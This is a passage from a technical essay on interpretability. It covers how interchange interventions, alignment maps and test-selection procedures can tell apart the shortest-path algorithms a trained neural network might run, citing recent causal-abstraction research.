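A swap can copy unwanted information other than walls. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the one-label swap assumes that we copy a's label but not whether a is settled. In the donor, a is one step from the anchor, so the algorithm has settled it by the end of round 2. If we copy that fact too, Dijkstra's algorithm never expands a in the base, and t gets the label 3 through b. Dijkstra's algorithm then gives the same results as breadth-first search on all three swaps.

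Pausing the donor after round 1 avoids this, because at that point a has the label 1 but is still in the queue. Copying everything about a into the base after round 2 gives t the label 2 again. Copying between different rounds is practical in a network that applies the same weights in every round, because the activity has the same format each time.

If we pause the two runs after different rounds, the labels that breadth-first search gives depend on whether we also copy the round number. Suppose we copy the whole state of the plain corridor after round 1 into the shortcut corridor after round 2. If that state includes the round number, breadth-first search gives cell 5 the label 5, as Dijkstra's algorithm does. If the network receives the round number from outside, the number stays at 2, every new label is 1 too high, and cell 5 gets the label 6. It is therefore simpler to pause both runs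 after the same round, unless we want to test the counter itself.

Comparing too little information is also a problem. If we read only whether the network has reached a cell, every final answer in the three swaps is "reached", so the swaps no longer distinguish the algorithms. An alignment that covers only the visited set has the same problem in the one-label swap, because cell a is visited in both mazes and the swap would change nothing.

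Reading the network during the run shows only part of the difference. When the plain state goes into the shortcut corridor, Bellman-Ford and value iteration reach cell 4 in round 3, while breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm reach it in round 4. The other two swaps still don't distinguish the algorithms, because every cell that could differ has either already been reached or is reached in the same round under all four.

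### Interchange abstraction

A candidate that passed every possible swap would meet the weaker of two standards that Lorenz and Tull (2026) compare in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*. This standard, interchange abstraction, requires the candidate and the network to correspond when we write values into the parts of the network that stand for the candidate's variables, but only for values that the network itself produces on some input. The stricter standard, constructive abstraction, requires them to correspond whatever values we write in. Lorenz and Tull introduce interchange abstraction for cases where it isn't practical to check arbitrary values.

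A swap can copy values from more than one donor, such as cell 1's label from one maze and cell 2's from another, even if no single maze produces both. Using separate donors quickly increases the number of possible tests. In an example with 81 possible inputs, Geiger and colleagues count 81², or 6,561, swaps with one donor for a given variable, and 81³, or 531,441, with a separate donor for each of two variables.

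*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines a similar restriction and describes it as the one practitioners typically use. Its version also allows a swap within the donor's run. For example, we could put the plain state into the shortcut corridor, let the run continue for a round, and copy a label from the result into a third maze.

Under these standards, we can reject a candidate that fits every ordinary run. Suppose a network runs Bellman-Ford and we propose that it runs breadth-first search. The proposal fits ordinary runs because the cells whose label equals the round number can be read as the search frontier. But if the network ran breadth-first search, it would output 5 when we put the plain state into the shortcut corridor. It outputs 2, so we reject the proposal.

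Interchange abstraction still leaves some differences untested. In the previous section, we planted a 0 in cell 2. A swap can't do this if every maze has its anchor at cell 0, because no donor has a 0 in cell 2. Allowing donors with the anchor at cell 2 makes the swap possible.

Even then, swaps cannot produce some other values. On an unweighted maze, every finite label in a Bellman-Ford run is at most k after round k, since labels start at 0 or infinity and a round can add at most 1. Swaps between runs paused after the same round preserve this limit. A version of Bellman-Ford could therefore include an extra instruction that resets any finite label larger than the round number to 0, and these swaps would never detect it, because the instruction would never take effect. Writing a 9 into cell 5 of the plain corridor after round 2 does reveal it, because ordinary Bellman-Ford ends with the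 correct label of 5 and the altered version ends with 0.

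## Counting the algorithms that survive a set of tests

To count how many algorithms a network might still be running, an investigator must first fix a list of candidates, an alignment and a set of permitted tests. Each candidate predicts an answer to each test, so a test groups the candidates by their predicted answers. The investigator keeps the group whose prediction matches the network's actual answer and rules out the others. The survivors are the candidates that no test has ruled out.

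Two candidates belong to the same class if they predict the same answer on every permitted test. These tests can never rule out one and keep the other, so we can count only classes. For example, adding the discounted version of value iteration as a fifth candidate would not add a class, because the discounted version responds to every intervention as value iteration does. *Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) proves a general version of this for causal models: tests can single out one model only if they separate every pair of models on the list.

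The four shortest-path algorithms form one class on ordinary unweighted mazes. Adding the three swaps from the previous section one at a time splits that class:

| Tests so far | Classes | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mazes | all four together | 1 |
| and the shortcut state into the plain corridor | value iteration; the other three | 2 |
| and one label, at a | value iteration; breadth-first search; Dijkstra with Bellman-Ford | 3 |
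| and the plain state into the shortcut corridor | each on its own | 4 |

We can work out this table without running the network, but we need the network's outputs to count the survivors. If it outputs 2 after the first swap, three candidates survive, and if it outputs 5, only value iteration does. If it outputs 4, none survive, so either the network runs something that isn't on the list or the alignment is wrong. A more flexible alignment can also let more candidates survive.

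### How many tests are needed

If each test has two possible answers, t tests can produce at most 2^t different sequences of answers. Classes with the same sequence remain tied, so separating C classes takes at least log₂ C tests, rounded up, in the worst case. Four classes therefore need at least two tests, and the one-label swap and the swap of the plain state into the shortcut corridor are enough to separate them. Choosing each test after seeing the earlier answers does not lower this minimum, because t tests can still produce at most 2^t sequences.

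A less balanced first test identifies some algorithms sooner and others later. Suppose we start by putting the shortcut state into the plain corridor. Identifying value iteration then takes one test, Bellman-Ford two, and breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm three each. If all four are equally likely, the average is 2.25 tests instead of 2.

A test with more than two possible answers can separate more algorithms than a yes-or-no test. When we wrote 0 into cell 3 of the six-cell corridor and read all six labels, each of the four algorithms had left a different set, so this one test separated them all.

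With longer lists of candidates, we may need more than the minimum number of tests. Eslami points out that the number of tests grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates only if some test always splits the survivors fairly evenly. Imagine 16 versions of Bellman-Ford, each of which freezes a different cell after that cell first receives a finite label. They all behave normally on unweighted mazes, where no label changes twice. Erasing one cell's label and checking whether it comes back tests only one version, so finding the right one can take 15 tests. If we can erase eight labels at once and check whether they all come back, four tests are enough.

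### Interventional Separation Selection

The swaps so far came from working through small mazes by hand. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, by Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, describes Interventional Separation Selection, a procedure for choosing such tests automatically. It starts from the version space, the set of all candidates that fit the ordinary observations. Each intervention has a cost, which measures how far it departs from the observed state. The separation cost of two candidates is the lowest cost of any permitted intervention on which they predict different answers, or infinity if there is none.

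The investigator chooses a limit R on the cost of an intervention and runs this loop:

```
V = all candidates that fit the ordinary observations
while an intervention of cost at most R separates two members of V:
    run the cheapest such intervention on the network
    V = the members of V that predicted the network's answer
```

To apply the loop to the four algorithms, suppose that the three swaps are the only permitted interventions and that a swap's cost is the number of labels it changes. The one-label swap costs 1, and the other two cost 3 each. With R = 3, the loop runs the one-label swap first. If the network outputs 2, Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford survive. Both predict 2 when the shortcut state goes into the plain corridor, so the loop skips that swap and puts the plain state into the shortcut corridor. If the network then outputs 5, only Dijkstra's algorithm survives,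 and if it outputs 2, only Bellman-Ford does. The two swaps cost 4 in total.

When the loop stops with at least one survivor, it certifies that every survivor agrees with the network on every permitted intervention of cost at most R, provided that the true algorithm was on the list. The true algorithm always predicts the network's answer, so the loop never removes it. When the loop stops, no permitted intervention separates any two survivors, so all of them agree with the true algorithm and therefore with the network. Every test separates at least two survivors and removes at least one, so a list of n candidates needs at most n − 1 tests.

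The certificate describes behaviour and may not identify a single algorithm. With R = 1, the loop would stop after the one-label swap, and Dijkstra's algorithm and Bellman-Ford might both survive. The certificate would still be correct, because the two agree on the only swap of cost 1.

An investigator can check the stopping condition by comparing the survivors' predictions, without knowing which survivor is right. The guarantee also holds if the loop picks separating interventions at random instead of choosing the one with the lowest cost, although the total cost may be higher. Every method must still incur the cost of ruling out the hardest rival. For example, to certify that a network runs Dijkstra's algorithm for R = 3, the investigator must run a swap that separates it from Bellman-Ford, and the only one available has a cost of 3.

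Finding a separating intervention is computationally hard in general, but when interventions can change only a few variables, a computer can try them all.

### An experiment with coloured digits

Khanzadeh and colleagues tested the procedure on images of three handwritten digits. The first digit, the pointer, selects the left of the other two if it is below 5 and the right one otherwise. The correct answer is 1 if the selected digit is 5 or more, and 0 if not. In the observed images, digits of 5 or more are always close to red and smaller ones close to green, so a network can get every answer right by using either the shapes or the colours.

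Ordinary image networks trained on 60,000 of these images made no errors on new images of the same kind. The researchers then edited one digit at a time, either recolouring it or replacing it with a digit of the other size. The networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer on 26% of these edits. A rule that uses only colour differs from it on 26.6%, so the networks had almost certainly learned to use colour. When one training digit in ten had a random colour, the networks' rate fell to 3%.

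More images of the original kind would not have revealed the problem. Khanzadeh and colleagues prove that if two candidates fit all ordinary observations but disagree on a share d of the permitted interventions, any report based on those observations alone is wrong, on average, on at least d/2 of the interventions for one of the two. This is because the report would be the same whichever candidate was correct. Breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford disagree on both of the swaps that separate all four algorithms, so d is 1 for this pair on those two swaps.

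For the main experiment, the researchers built networks in which a single unit holds the network's information about each digit. They knew the rest of the structure, but not how each unit responds to shape and colour. There are infinitely many possible responses, so they counted candidates as agreeing if their output probabilities were within 0.05 of each other. They measured the size of a recolouring by the change in hue, on a scale from 0 to 1.

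With R = 0.5, the procedure issued a certificate after an average of 13.6 interventions per image, at a total cost of 4.0. The total cost was 33.9 when interventions were chosen at random with the same stopping condition. Raising R to 1 also allowed the procedure to replace a digit, and it needed 37.6 interventions. In the 1,728 runs where the network's true response was among the candidates, every certificate held on every permitted intervention.

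In a simpler version, the ink is either red or green, and each of the three units follows one of four rules: it detects a large digit, red ink, both together, or at least one of the two. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidates, so separating them all takes at least log₂ 64 = 6 tests. When an intervention could change up to two properties of the image, the procedure never needed more than this minimum. When it could change only one, about 3 tests were enough, because many of the 64 candidates then belonged to the same class.

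These results are good evidence that the procedure works when the investigator knows which parts of the network to examine. A maze network doesn't have one unit per label, so the investigator would first have to find an alignment.

### When the true algorithm is not on the list

The weakest part of the method is its premise that the true algorithm is on the list. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested what happens when this premise is false by building networks with a bypass. Each had a unit that reported the pointer digit, but the network chose between left and right using a separate part that the candidates didn't include. Every candidate predicted that changing the unit could change which digit the network selected, but changing it had no effect.

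When R was 1 and the permitted interventions included changes to the pointer unit, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate. The procedure runs only interventions on which the candidates disagree. All the candidates made the same wrong prediction about the pointer unit, so the procedure did not select interventions to test that prediction. When it changed the unit for another purpose, it wrongly treated the result as information about one of the other digits.

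Running some random interventions afterwards, including ones on which the survivors agree, can catch false certificates. Twenty of these checks refuted 69% of them. If a certificate is wrong on a share ρ of the permitted interventions, about 3/ρ random checks give a 95% chance of catching it. Twenty checks are therefore reliable only against certificates that are wrong on at least about one in seven of the permitted interventions.

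The same thing could happen with mazes. A network that runs Bellman-Ford on stored walls can give the same answers as Dijkstra's algorithm on the two decisive swaps. If the list contains only the four algorithms that read the walls from the base maze, Dijkstra's algorithm survives and the loop stops. Swapping in the donor with an extra passage between cells 3 and 5 would reveal the mistake, but the procedure would never choose that swap because all four candidates predict the same answer for it.

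I would therefore reserve some tests for swaps where every candidate predicts the same result. These tests can't help choose among the candidates, but once the survivors agree on everything, only they can show that every candidate is wrong.

### Why a high average can mislead

Researchers usually report IIA, an average over swaps, without counting the surviving algorithms. A wrong candidate can still have a high IIA. Suppose two candidates give different answers on only 3% of the swaps in a test set. A network that runs one of them exactly will score 100% under that one and 97% under the other. Someone who tested only the wrong candidate might well attribute the missing 3% to noise.

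The score alone can't show whether it is noise. Suppose we run 1,000 swaps, of which 30 separate candidates A and B, and compare two networks:

| Network | Matches A on the 30 separating swaps | Matches A on the other 970 | IIA under A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs B exactly | 0 | 970 | 97% |
| Runs A with scattered errors | 29 | 941 | 97% |

The two networks have the same IIA under A, but A describes only the second one correctly. Reporting the score on the separating swaps alongside the average would be more informative.

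If separating swaps are rare, a random sample may not contain any. When they make up a share p of all swaps, n random swaps include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, it takes 299 swaps to raise this probability to 95%, and on average only about three of them separate the candidates. But if we have written down both candidates, we can compute their predictions for every swap in advance and run only the swaps where the predictions differ.

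Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask whether an explanation with an IIA of 70% is mostly right or could be completely misleading. They trained the language model GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors, then looked for partial sums inside it. In the middle layers, x + y, y + z and x + z all had intermediate scores, so no single order of addition described the network well. The only candidate with a perfect score at every layer had the complete sum as its one intermediate variable, so it doesn't explain the order of addition.

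They solve this by assigning different inputs to different candidates. In a second task, with 64 logical expressions as inputs, they compared two candidates that each matched the network perfectly on at most half of the inputs. A combination of the two covered 75%. Some improvement is expected, since the method assigns each input according to which candidate fits it, but the result suggests that a network may go through a computation at different speeds on different inputs.

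Comparing alignments by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) may not be useful when their scores are all very high. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) used the activity an alignment picks out to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct. Alignments with higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but further increases no longer helped once IIA was close to 1.

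Looking at the worst cases can reveal more than measuring an aggregate score more precisely. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) examined three published circuits, small parts of a language model that supposedly do a particular task on their own, by searching for inputs on which the circuit and the full model differ most. The circuit for working out who receives something in a sentence failed on a significant fraction of inputs, most severely when the object was romantic, such as a kiss or a necklace. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also warns that an aggregate score can hide failures on individual inputs.

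### Finding the inputs on which a candidate fails

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, turn this idea into a method for sorting inputs by whether a candidate works on them. It has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for one of the candidate's variables.
3. Swap that variable between every pair of inputs, in both directions, and link the pair if the network matches the candidate both times. Then look for a large group, or bucket, in which at least 98% of pairs have a link.
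4. Train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

The last step checks whether the buckets reflect a real difference between inputs or are an accident of the sample.

Li and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to judge statements of the form "(p and q) or r". This formula is equivalent to "(p or r) and (q or r)", so correct answers don't show which of the two the network computes. They deliberately began with a candidate that had only one variable, the final answer. This candidate had an IIA of about 78% at one location in layer 7.

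The inputs fell into two buckets, depending on whether "p and q" was true. We can see why if we suppose that the location holds only r. A swap then copies r from the donor, while the candidate expects it to copy the donor's final answer:

| "p and q" in base | "p and q" in donor | Network's answer | Candidate's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | donor's r | donor's r |
| true | true | true | true |
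| true | false | true | donor's r |
| false | true | donor's r | true |

The two agree whenever "p and q" has the same value in both inputs. When it differs, they disagree if the donor's r is false. With p, q and r each true half the time, "p and q" differs between base and donor in 3/8 of pairs. Half of those swaps fail, so the expected IIA is 13/16, or 81%, close to the 78% that Li and colleagues measured. A network using r in exactly the way described would therefore produce nearly the measured score, even though that score looks like a rough approximation to the right answer.

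The buckets also suggest what to add to the candidate. Li and colleagues made "p and q" a separate variable and found another location that matched it almost perfectly. When they applied the method to an earlier, less accurate location for "p and q", the inputs split again, this time according to p. They concluded that the network computes "(p and q) or r". The nearly perfect match is good evidence for this, because the other formula never computes "p and q".

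The method also worked on a larger language model, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. The model received ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and had to identify who filled a particular container. In the candidate algorithm, the model looks up the answer by the position of the sentence. Only 24% of input pairs had a link, but most of the inputs that worked had questions about the first three sentences or the last one. IIA was 90% on inputs selected by that rule and 98% on inputs selected by a classifier applied to the model's internal activity, so position does not fully explain where the candidate works.

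A bucket can also score high for a trivial reason. In a third experiment, on Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues looked for activity that represents the language people speak in a city. IIA on new examples was only 14.3%, but it was about 98% within buckets of English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities. A swap between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a high score there is little evidence that the alignment found the language. The useful finding is that swaps between languages mostly failed.

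Suppose a network runs Bellman-Ford and our candidate is breadth-first search. We swap whole states after round 2 among three mazes: the plain corridor, the corridor with an extra passage between cells 3 and 5, and the shortcut corridor. The first two are linked, but only because their states are identical after that round. Neither is linked to the shortcut corridor, because when we put either state into it, the network outputs 2 where the candidate predicts 5. This split points to the passage that starts at the anchor, which breadth-first search would ignore after the swap.

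This can help an investigator write down a rival missing from the list, which Interventional Separation Selection cannot do. It still requires a task and an initial candidate, and Li and colleagues tested it mostly on single-variable candidates. They note that large buckets may be hard to find when several variables interact. Shortest-path algorithms have a label for every cell, so a small alignment error at each cell could break most of the links.

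## How a flexible alignment lets more algorithms through

The counts of surviving algorithms so far assumed that the alignment was known. In practice, investigators have to search for one, and they usually run a separate search for each candidate algorithm. A wrong candidate then has as many chances to fit as there are alignments to try.

The "p and q" example, in which rotating the activity by 20 degrees let a correct candidate pass, comes from the paper in which Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, the usual search method. In that tiny network, one could calculate the angle from the weights. In a larger network the right rotation isn't known in advance, so the method starts from an arbitrary one, runs swaps in the rotated coordinates, and compares the network's outputs with the candidate's predictions. It then adjusts the rotation slightly to bring the two closer,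 and repeats. The network's weights never change, but the candidate's predictions guide every adjustment. If the candidate is wrong, the method still searches for a rotation in which swaps make the network behave as that candidate would.

### Several algorithms in one small network

Some networks are small enough to try every alignment. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are 56 formulas for XOR that use "and", "or" and "not" with at most three levels of nesting. The researchers took two of them and tried every way of assigning each formula's intermediate values to groups of units. They kept the mappings with an IIA of 100% and left out any that another mapping already covered. They found 159 mappings, including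 some for each formula.

They also started from the network and looked for circuits, parts of it that still compute XOR without the rest. They found 85 circuits that made no errors. They then counted the ways to read every unit as a logic gate, called interpretations, and found 45,543 in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

A single unit from another of their XOR networks shows where such numbers come from. Its activity has three levels:

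| True inputs | Activity | Reading with a cut at 0.321 | Reading with a cut at −0.003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| one | in between | 0 | 1 |
| both | below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |

With the first cut, the unit computes "neither", and with the second it computes "not both". Both interpretations fit the unit's activity, and the number of possible combinations multiplies across units.

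These counts exaggerate how many different algorithms fit. When Méloux and colleagues tested all 56 formulas on this second network, only four had a valid mapping. Two of them, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", store the same two facts and differ only in whether a high value stands for true or false, so they respond alike to every intervention. The other two store one of the facts twice. Exhaustive testing therefore narrowed the candidates to four closely related formulas, a better result than the 159 mappings suggest.

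Larger networks allowed many more explanations. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on more logic gates at once lowered the counts up to four gates, with no clear change beyond that. The researchers had expected a decrease because learning more tasks leaves a network less spare capacity. This is mildly encouraging for maze networks, which have to label every cell, but their hidden state is far larger than a few units.

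### With no limit on the map, every algorithm fits

All those mappings used the network's units as they are. Sutter and colleagues consider what happens if an alignment may recode a layer's activity in any one-to-one way, however complicated. The investigator recodes the activity, copies some of the new coordinates from the donor and converts the result back. They prove that for any algorithm that solves the task, some recoding makes the network pass every swap, provided that five premises hold:

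1. The inputs are countable, so one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on.
2. No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activity.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer, meaning that some setting of the layer's activity leads to it.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in each layer.
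5. The network solves the task.

The proof stores a table of answers in the recoding. There are more real numbers than inputs, so a recoding can give each input its own number in every coordinate. Suppose the first coordinate stands for a variable of the candidate. Copying that coordinate from the donor gives it the donor's number, while the spare coordinate keeps the base's number. If this combination never occurs in an ordinary run, the recoding can convert it back into any unused activity. We choose activity that leads to the answer the candidate predicts for that base and donor, and the third premise guarantees that such activity exists. The recoding therefore produces the candidate's predicted answers even if the network has nothing in common with the candidate.

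### Whether a maze network meets the premises

The first and last premises cause no difficulty. There are finitely many unweighted mazes of a given size, and we would not ask which algorithm a network runs if it failed on them.

The fourth premise holds for algorithms that update a whole layer of cells per round. It can fail for the version of Dijkstra's algorithm that settles one cell at a time. In an open room of 10 by 10 cells with the anchor in a corner, that version takes 100 steps in sequence, but the farthest cell is 18 moves away. A network that stops after 18 rounds, with one layer of computation per round, cannot perform those 100 steps in sequence.

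The second premise is more doubtful. Take the six-cell maze again:

```
A  C  E  F
B  D  #  #
```

If we wall off D from C, D is still two steps from A through B, and no label changes in any round. A network whose hidden state holds only labels therefore has the same hidden state with or without that wall, so it has lost information about the walls. It must reread the maze in every round, because later labels depend on the walls. We could satisfy the theorem's premise by counting the maze as part of every layer, but the recoding could then alter the walls along with the labels. If the investigator recodes only the hidden state, the theorem does not apply.

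A network that reads the maze once comes closer to meeting the premise, since it must store the walls for as long as it needs them. It may still discard the walls around cells it has finished with. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that common components, such as units that output 0 for every negative input, can destroy information. They also prove that transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost surely preserve all information before training.

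Rereading the maze can also break the third premise. Suppose a network runs Bellman-Ford exactly and rereads the shortcut corridor, where a passage joins cells 0 and 4. After receiving the plain corridor's state, breadth-first search would end with the labels 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If at least one round remains, the network cannot produce these labels, whatever we write into its hidden state. If the anchor's label is 0 at the start of the last round, cell 4 ends the round with a label of at most 1 rather than 4. If the anchor starts that round with any other label, either the anchor or one of its neighbours ends with the wrong label. This protection is weaker in practice, because a trained network may not follow its usual rule when its hidden state is very unusual.

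Swapping the whole hidden state is safer still, because when we copy every coordinate, the recoding and its reversal cancel out and the result is the same under every alignment. So if the network rereads the walls and keeps everything else in the copied state, the two whole-state swaps between the plain and shortcut corridors separate Bellman-Ford and value iteration from each other, and from breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm, without any search for an alignment. Only separating breadth-first search from Dijkstra's algorithm still requires that search, because the test copies a single label.

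### What a search finds in practice

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. To test whether a search would succeed, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. They began with the earlier task of judging whether two pairs of items are both matched or both mismatched, using a candidate algorithm that checks each pair separately. With the most complex map, the candidate's IIA exceeded 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

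On trained networks, rotations fitted this candidate much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons in separate places. The difference between layers vanished with the flexible map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that agreement under interventions does not reveal where a network represents a variable. Another candidate, which copies the first item, stayed at about 50% under every map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for it.

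The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In a typical sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The candidate's only intermediate variable records the order of the names. With a flexible map, the candidate's IIA was 100% on untrained models of every size, even though none of them could do the task, so a perfect score can come entirely from the map.

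### Keeping the map linear

Simpler maps did not fit as easily. On the largest Pythia model, a linear map's IIA came close to perfect only late in training and roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. This is a good reason to prefer linear maps, although Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn it into a formal argument.

Geiger, Harding and Icard offer another reason to favor linear maps. If a linear map can extract some information, the rest of the network can probably read it easily too. But they cite small recurrent networks that store sequences of symbols in a form no linear map can separate. They also cite researchers who consider even linear maps too permissive. On their account, whether a system implements an algorithm depends on which maps we allow. Anyone who claims that a network runs breadth-first search should therefore say which maps they allowed when looking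 for an alignment.

Requiring the alignment to be linear doesn't restrict the search for labels much. A swap copies the activity along a direction without decoding it, so it works whether the network stores the distance d or 0.5^d there.

Restricting the map to be linear matters more for the frontier. After round k, frontier cells have label k, cells reached earlier have smaller labels, and unreached cells have label infinity. If a Bellman-Ford network stores each label as one number along one direction, no linear coordinate is high for frontier cells and low for all others. A non-linear map could construct such a coordinate and make breadth-first search look plausible. But if the network has a separate unit for each possible distance, the unit for k marks the frontier in round k, and a linear map would be enough to recover it.

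Linear maps can also connect features that the network keeps separate. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. An added unit records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections. A linear map can combine this unit with the direction that controls the verb, so that copying the combination from a sentence about a woman makes the verb plural. The model then appears to use gender to choose the verb, although the added unit has no effect on the verb.

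An invertible linear map can provably do this whenever one direction separates two groups of inputs cleanly enough and another direction controls the output. A similar theorem holds for rotations under stricter conditions.

They found a more realistic case in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. The candidate algorithm has a variable for whether to carry a 1 from the ones column. Copying "no carry" into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations did not align this variable well, but a slightly more flexible linear map did. When they removed the two coordinates that the map used, accuracy fell only to 98.8%, so the model doesn't seem to need them for addition, although networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

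The same check would be useful in a maze network. If removing the supposed frontier stops the search from spreading, the network probably uses it. If the network still solves its mazes, the frontier may be an artefact of the alignment map, or the network may have a second copy of the frontier.

### One map for all four algorithms

A memorised table of answers is much less likely to pass if the map is tested on swaps that were not used to fit it. In the language task, the fitted map worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with new names. The maps in *Parasite Features* also did well on held-out inputs. This check is therefore better at catching memorised answers than at catching a wrong map that follows a regular pattern. For mazes, we should hold out whole types of maze and some of the cells. If the network applies the same weights at every cell, a map fitted at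 some cells should work at the others.

Even with this precaution, each rival gets its own search. The four shortest-path algorithms allow a stricter procedure because their traces match on undisturbed runs. We can therefore fit one label decoder to those runs and use it to test all four. The fitting uses no swaps on which the algorithms disagree, so it can't favour one of them.

The decoder may read a copy of the labels that the network doesn't use. In the one-label swap, copying that activity would leave t's label at 3, and we might conclude that the network runs breadth-first search. We can guard against this by first copying a cell's label after the last round, just before the network gives its answer. Under all four algorithms, the network should then report the donor's label for that cell. If it does not, the decoder has found the wrong activity. We could also fit the decoder on swaps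 like this one, where all four algorithms give the same result, and keep the swaps where their results differ for the test. The network might still compute with one copy and report its answer from another, which is another reason to run the whole-state swaps.

### Comparison networks and unexplained activity

Running the same search for an alignment on an untrained network shows how much of a score comes from the alignment map. For the Pythia models, this comparison would have shown that an IIA of 100% was not evidence that they used the algorithm. A lower score on the untrained network is less informative, because training might have taught the network a rival algorithm.

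A better comparison is a network built to run the rival algorithm. We could set a network's weights by hand to run Bellman-Ford, then look for an alignment between it and breadth-first search. The resulting IIA shows how well a wrong candidate can score with that kind of map. A trained network would have to score clearly higher before we took breadth-first search seriously.

Sun and Toneva compare networks directly, without naming a candidate algorithm or fitting an alignment to one. On the task of naming who receives something, their similarity score averaged 0.73 within one family of language models, 0.92 within another, and 0.13 between the two. This agreed with earlier studies that found different mechanisms in the two families. But the method compares activity on ordinary inputs, where the four shortest-path algorithms match. Separating them would require comparing the networks' activity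 after a swap.

Researchers have also begun to test the scores themselves. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tried more than thirty measures on ten systems whose correct explanations they knew, including a gas, a logic circuit and a microprocessor. They also wrote deliberately wrong explanations for each system. In six further experiments, each with one subtle fault, IIA detected the fault in only two.

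Their own measure, Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six. It can compare intermediate variables as well as outputs, and it puts random noise in place of the activity that the explanation leaves out. If the explanation is right, this activity has no influence, so any effect of the noise counts as an error. The number of interventions needed to expose a wrong explanation depended on how rarely the explanation failed, not on the size of the network.

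Noise of this kind would be a useful test of Bellman-Ford, which stores only labels. Randomising everything in the hidden state except the labels and any stored walls should have no effect. In a network that runs breadth-first search, the noise would damage the frontier and change the answer. It would probably also expose the table of answers in the theorem's proof, which depends on the spare coordinate to identify the base.

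The noise can also make a correct explanation look worse, as it did in one of the six experiments. Méloux and colleagues warn that their measure takes the map as given, so on its own it does not rule out a map made complicated enough to pass.

### Accepting more than one explanation

We might not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues (2025) draw a comparison with classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that assume different underlying quantities but predict the same motions. If several explanations of a network predict its behaviour and help people control it, we could keep them all.

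This is sensible for value iteration and its discounted version, which no intervention can tell apart. It doesn't work for Bellman-Ford and value iteration, although it can seem to when each has its own alignment. If each algorithm passes all the swaps defined by its own alignment, the two sets of predictions concern different operations on the network, so both can be correct. Comparing the algorithms requires a test that doesn't use an alignment, such as the earlier one of closing a passage after the network has finished. The two algorithms predict different labels there, so at most one prediction can be right.

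## What tests on trained maze and graph networks have shown

Few researchers have run tests like these on trained networks, and hardly any have tested which of the four shortest-path algorithms a network runs. The existing studies have still ruled out many possibilities, and they found that several of the networks run a procedure that is not among the four.

### Reading reachability off the distance

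He et al. trained one graph network simultaneously to compute each node's shortest-path distance from a source, as Bellman-Ford does, and to predict whether breadth-first search would reach the node. The network has two layers, one for each round, so "reachable" means reachable within two steps. At the start, the source has distance 0 and every other node has 1,000, which stands for infinity. A separate input marks the source with a 1 for the reachability task.

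The network could solve the second task by spreading that mark from neighbour to neighbour, as breadth-first search spreads its visited set, or by ignoring the mark and checking whether a node's distance is still very large. The training graphs had at most 6 nodes. On test graphs of up to 200 nodes, the network answered every reachability question correctly, as it would with either method.

To find out which one it used, He and colleagues ran the network on ordinary graphs and on corrupted copies in which all edge weights were 0 and the starting values were reversed. They estimated how much the output would change if a single connection carried its activity from the corrupted run. They then built a circuit from 11 of the network's 18,432 connections, chosen from those with the largest effects. On its own, this circuit answers 98.3% of the reachability questions correctly. Without it, the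 network labels every node reachable and scores 82%.

The circuit's weights give the reachability output as

```
output = 2.6463 - 0.2927 × h
```

where `h` is the activity of a unit that represents the shortest-path distance. A positive output means "reachable". The circuit therefore does no separate breadth-first search, and it should call a node unreachable once `h` exceeds 2.6463 / 0.2927, or about 9.04.

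We can use this formula to find an input that would separate the two methods. Suppose for now that `h` equals the distance, and that a source is joined to u and u to v. If both edges have weight 3, v is at distance 6 and the output is 0.89, so the circuit classifies v as reachable. If both have weight 10, the distance is 20 and the output is −3.21, so the circuit classifies v as unreachable. Breadth-first search ignores the weights, so it would classify v as reachable in both cases.

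The paper does not give the scale of `h`. In another of its networks, a unit holds only about 0.57 times the quantity it represents. If `h` is c times the distance, the answer changes at a distance of 9.04/c. One hint that c is close to 1 is that the largest possible distance in the main family of training paths is 9, just below 9.04. But the training set also included paths with random weights, so this could be a coincidence.

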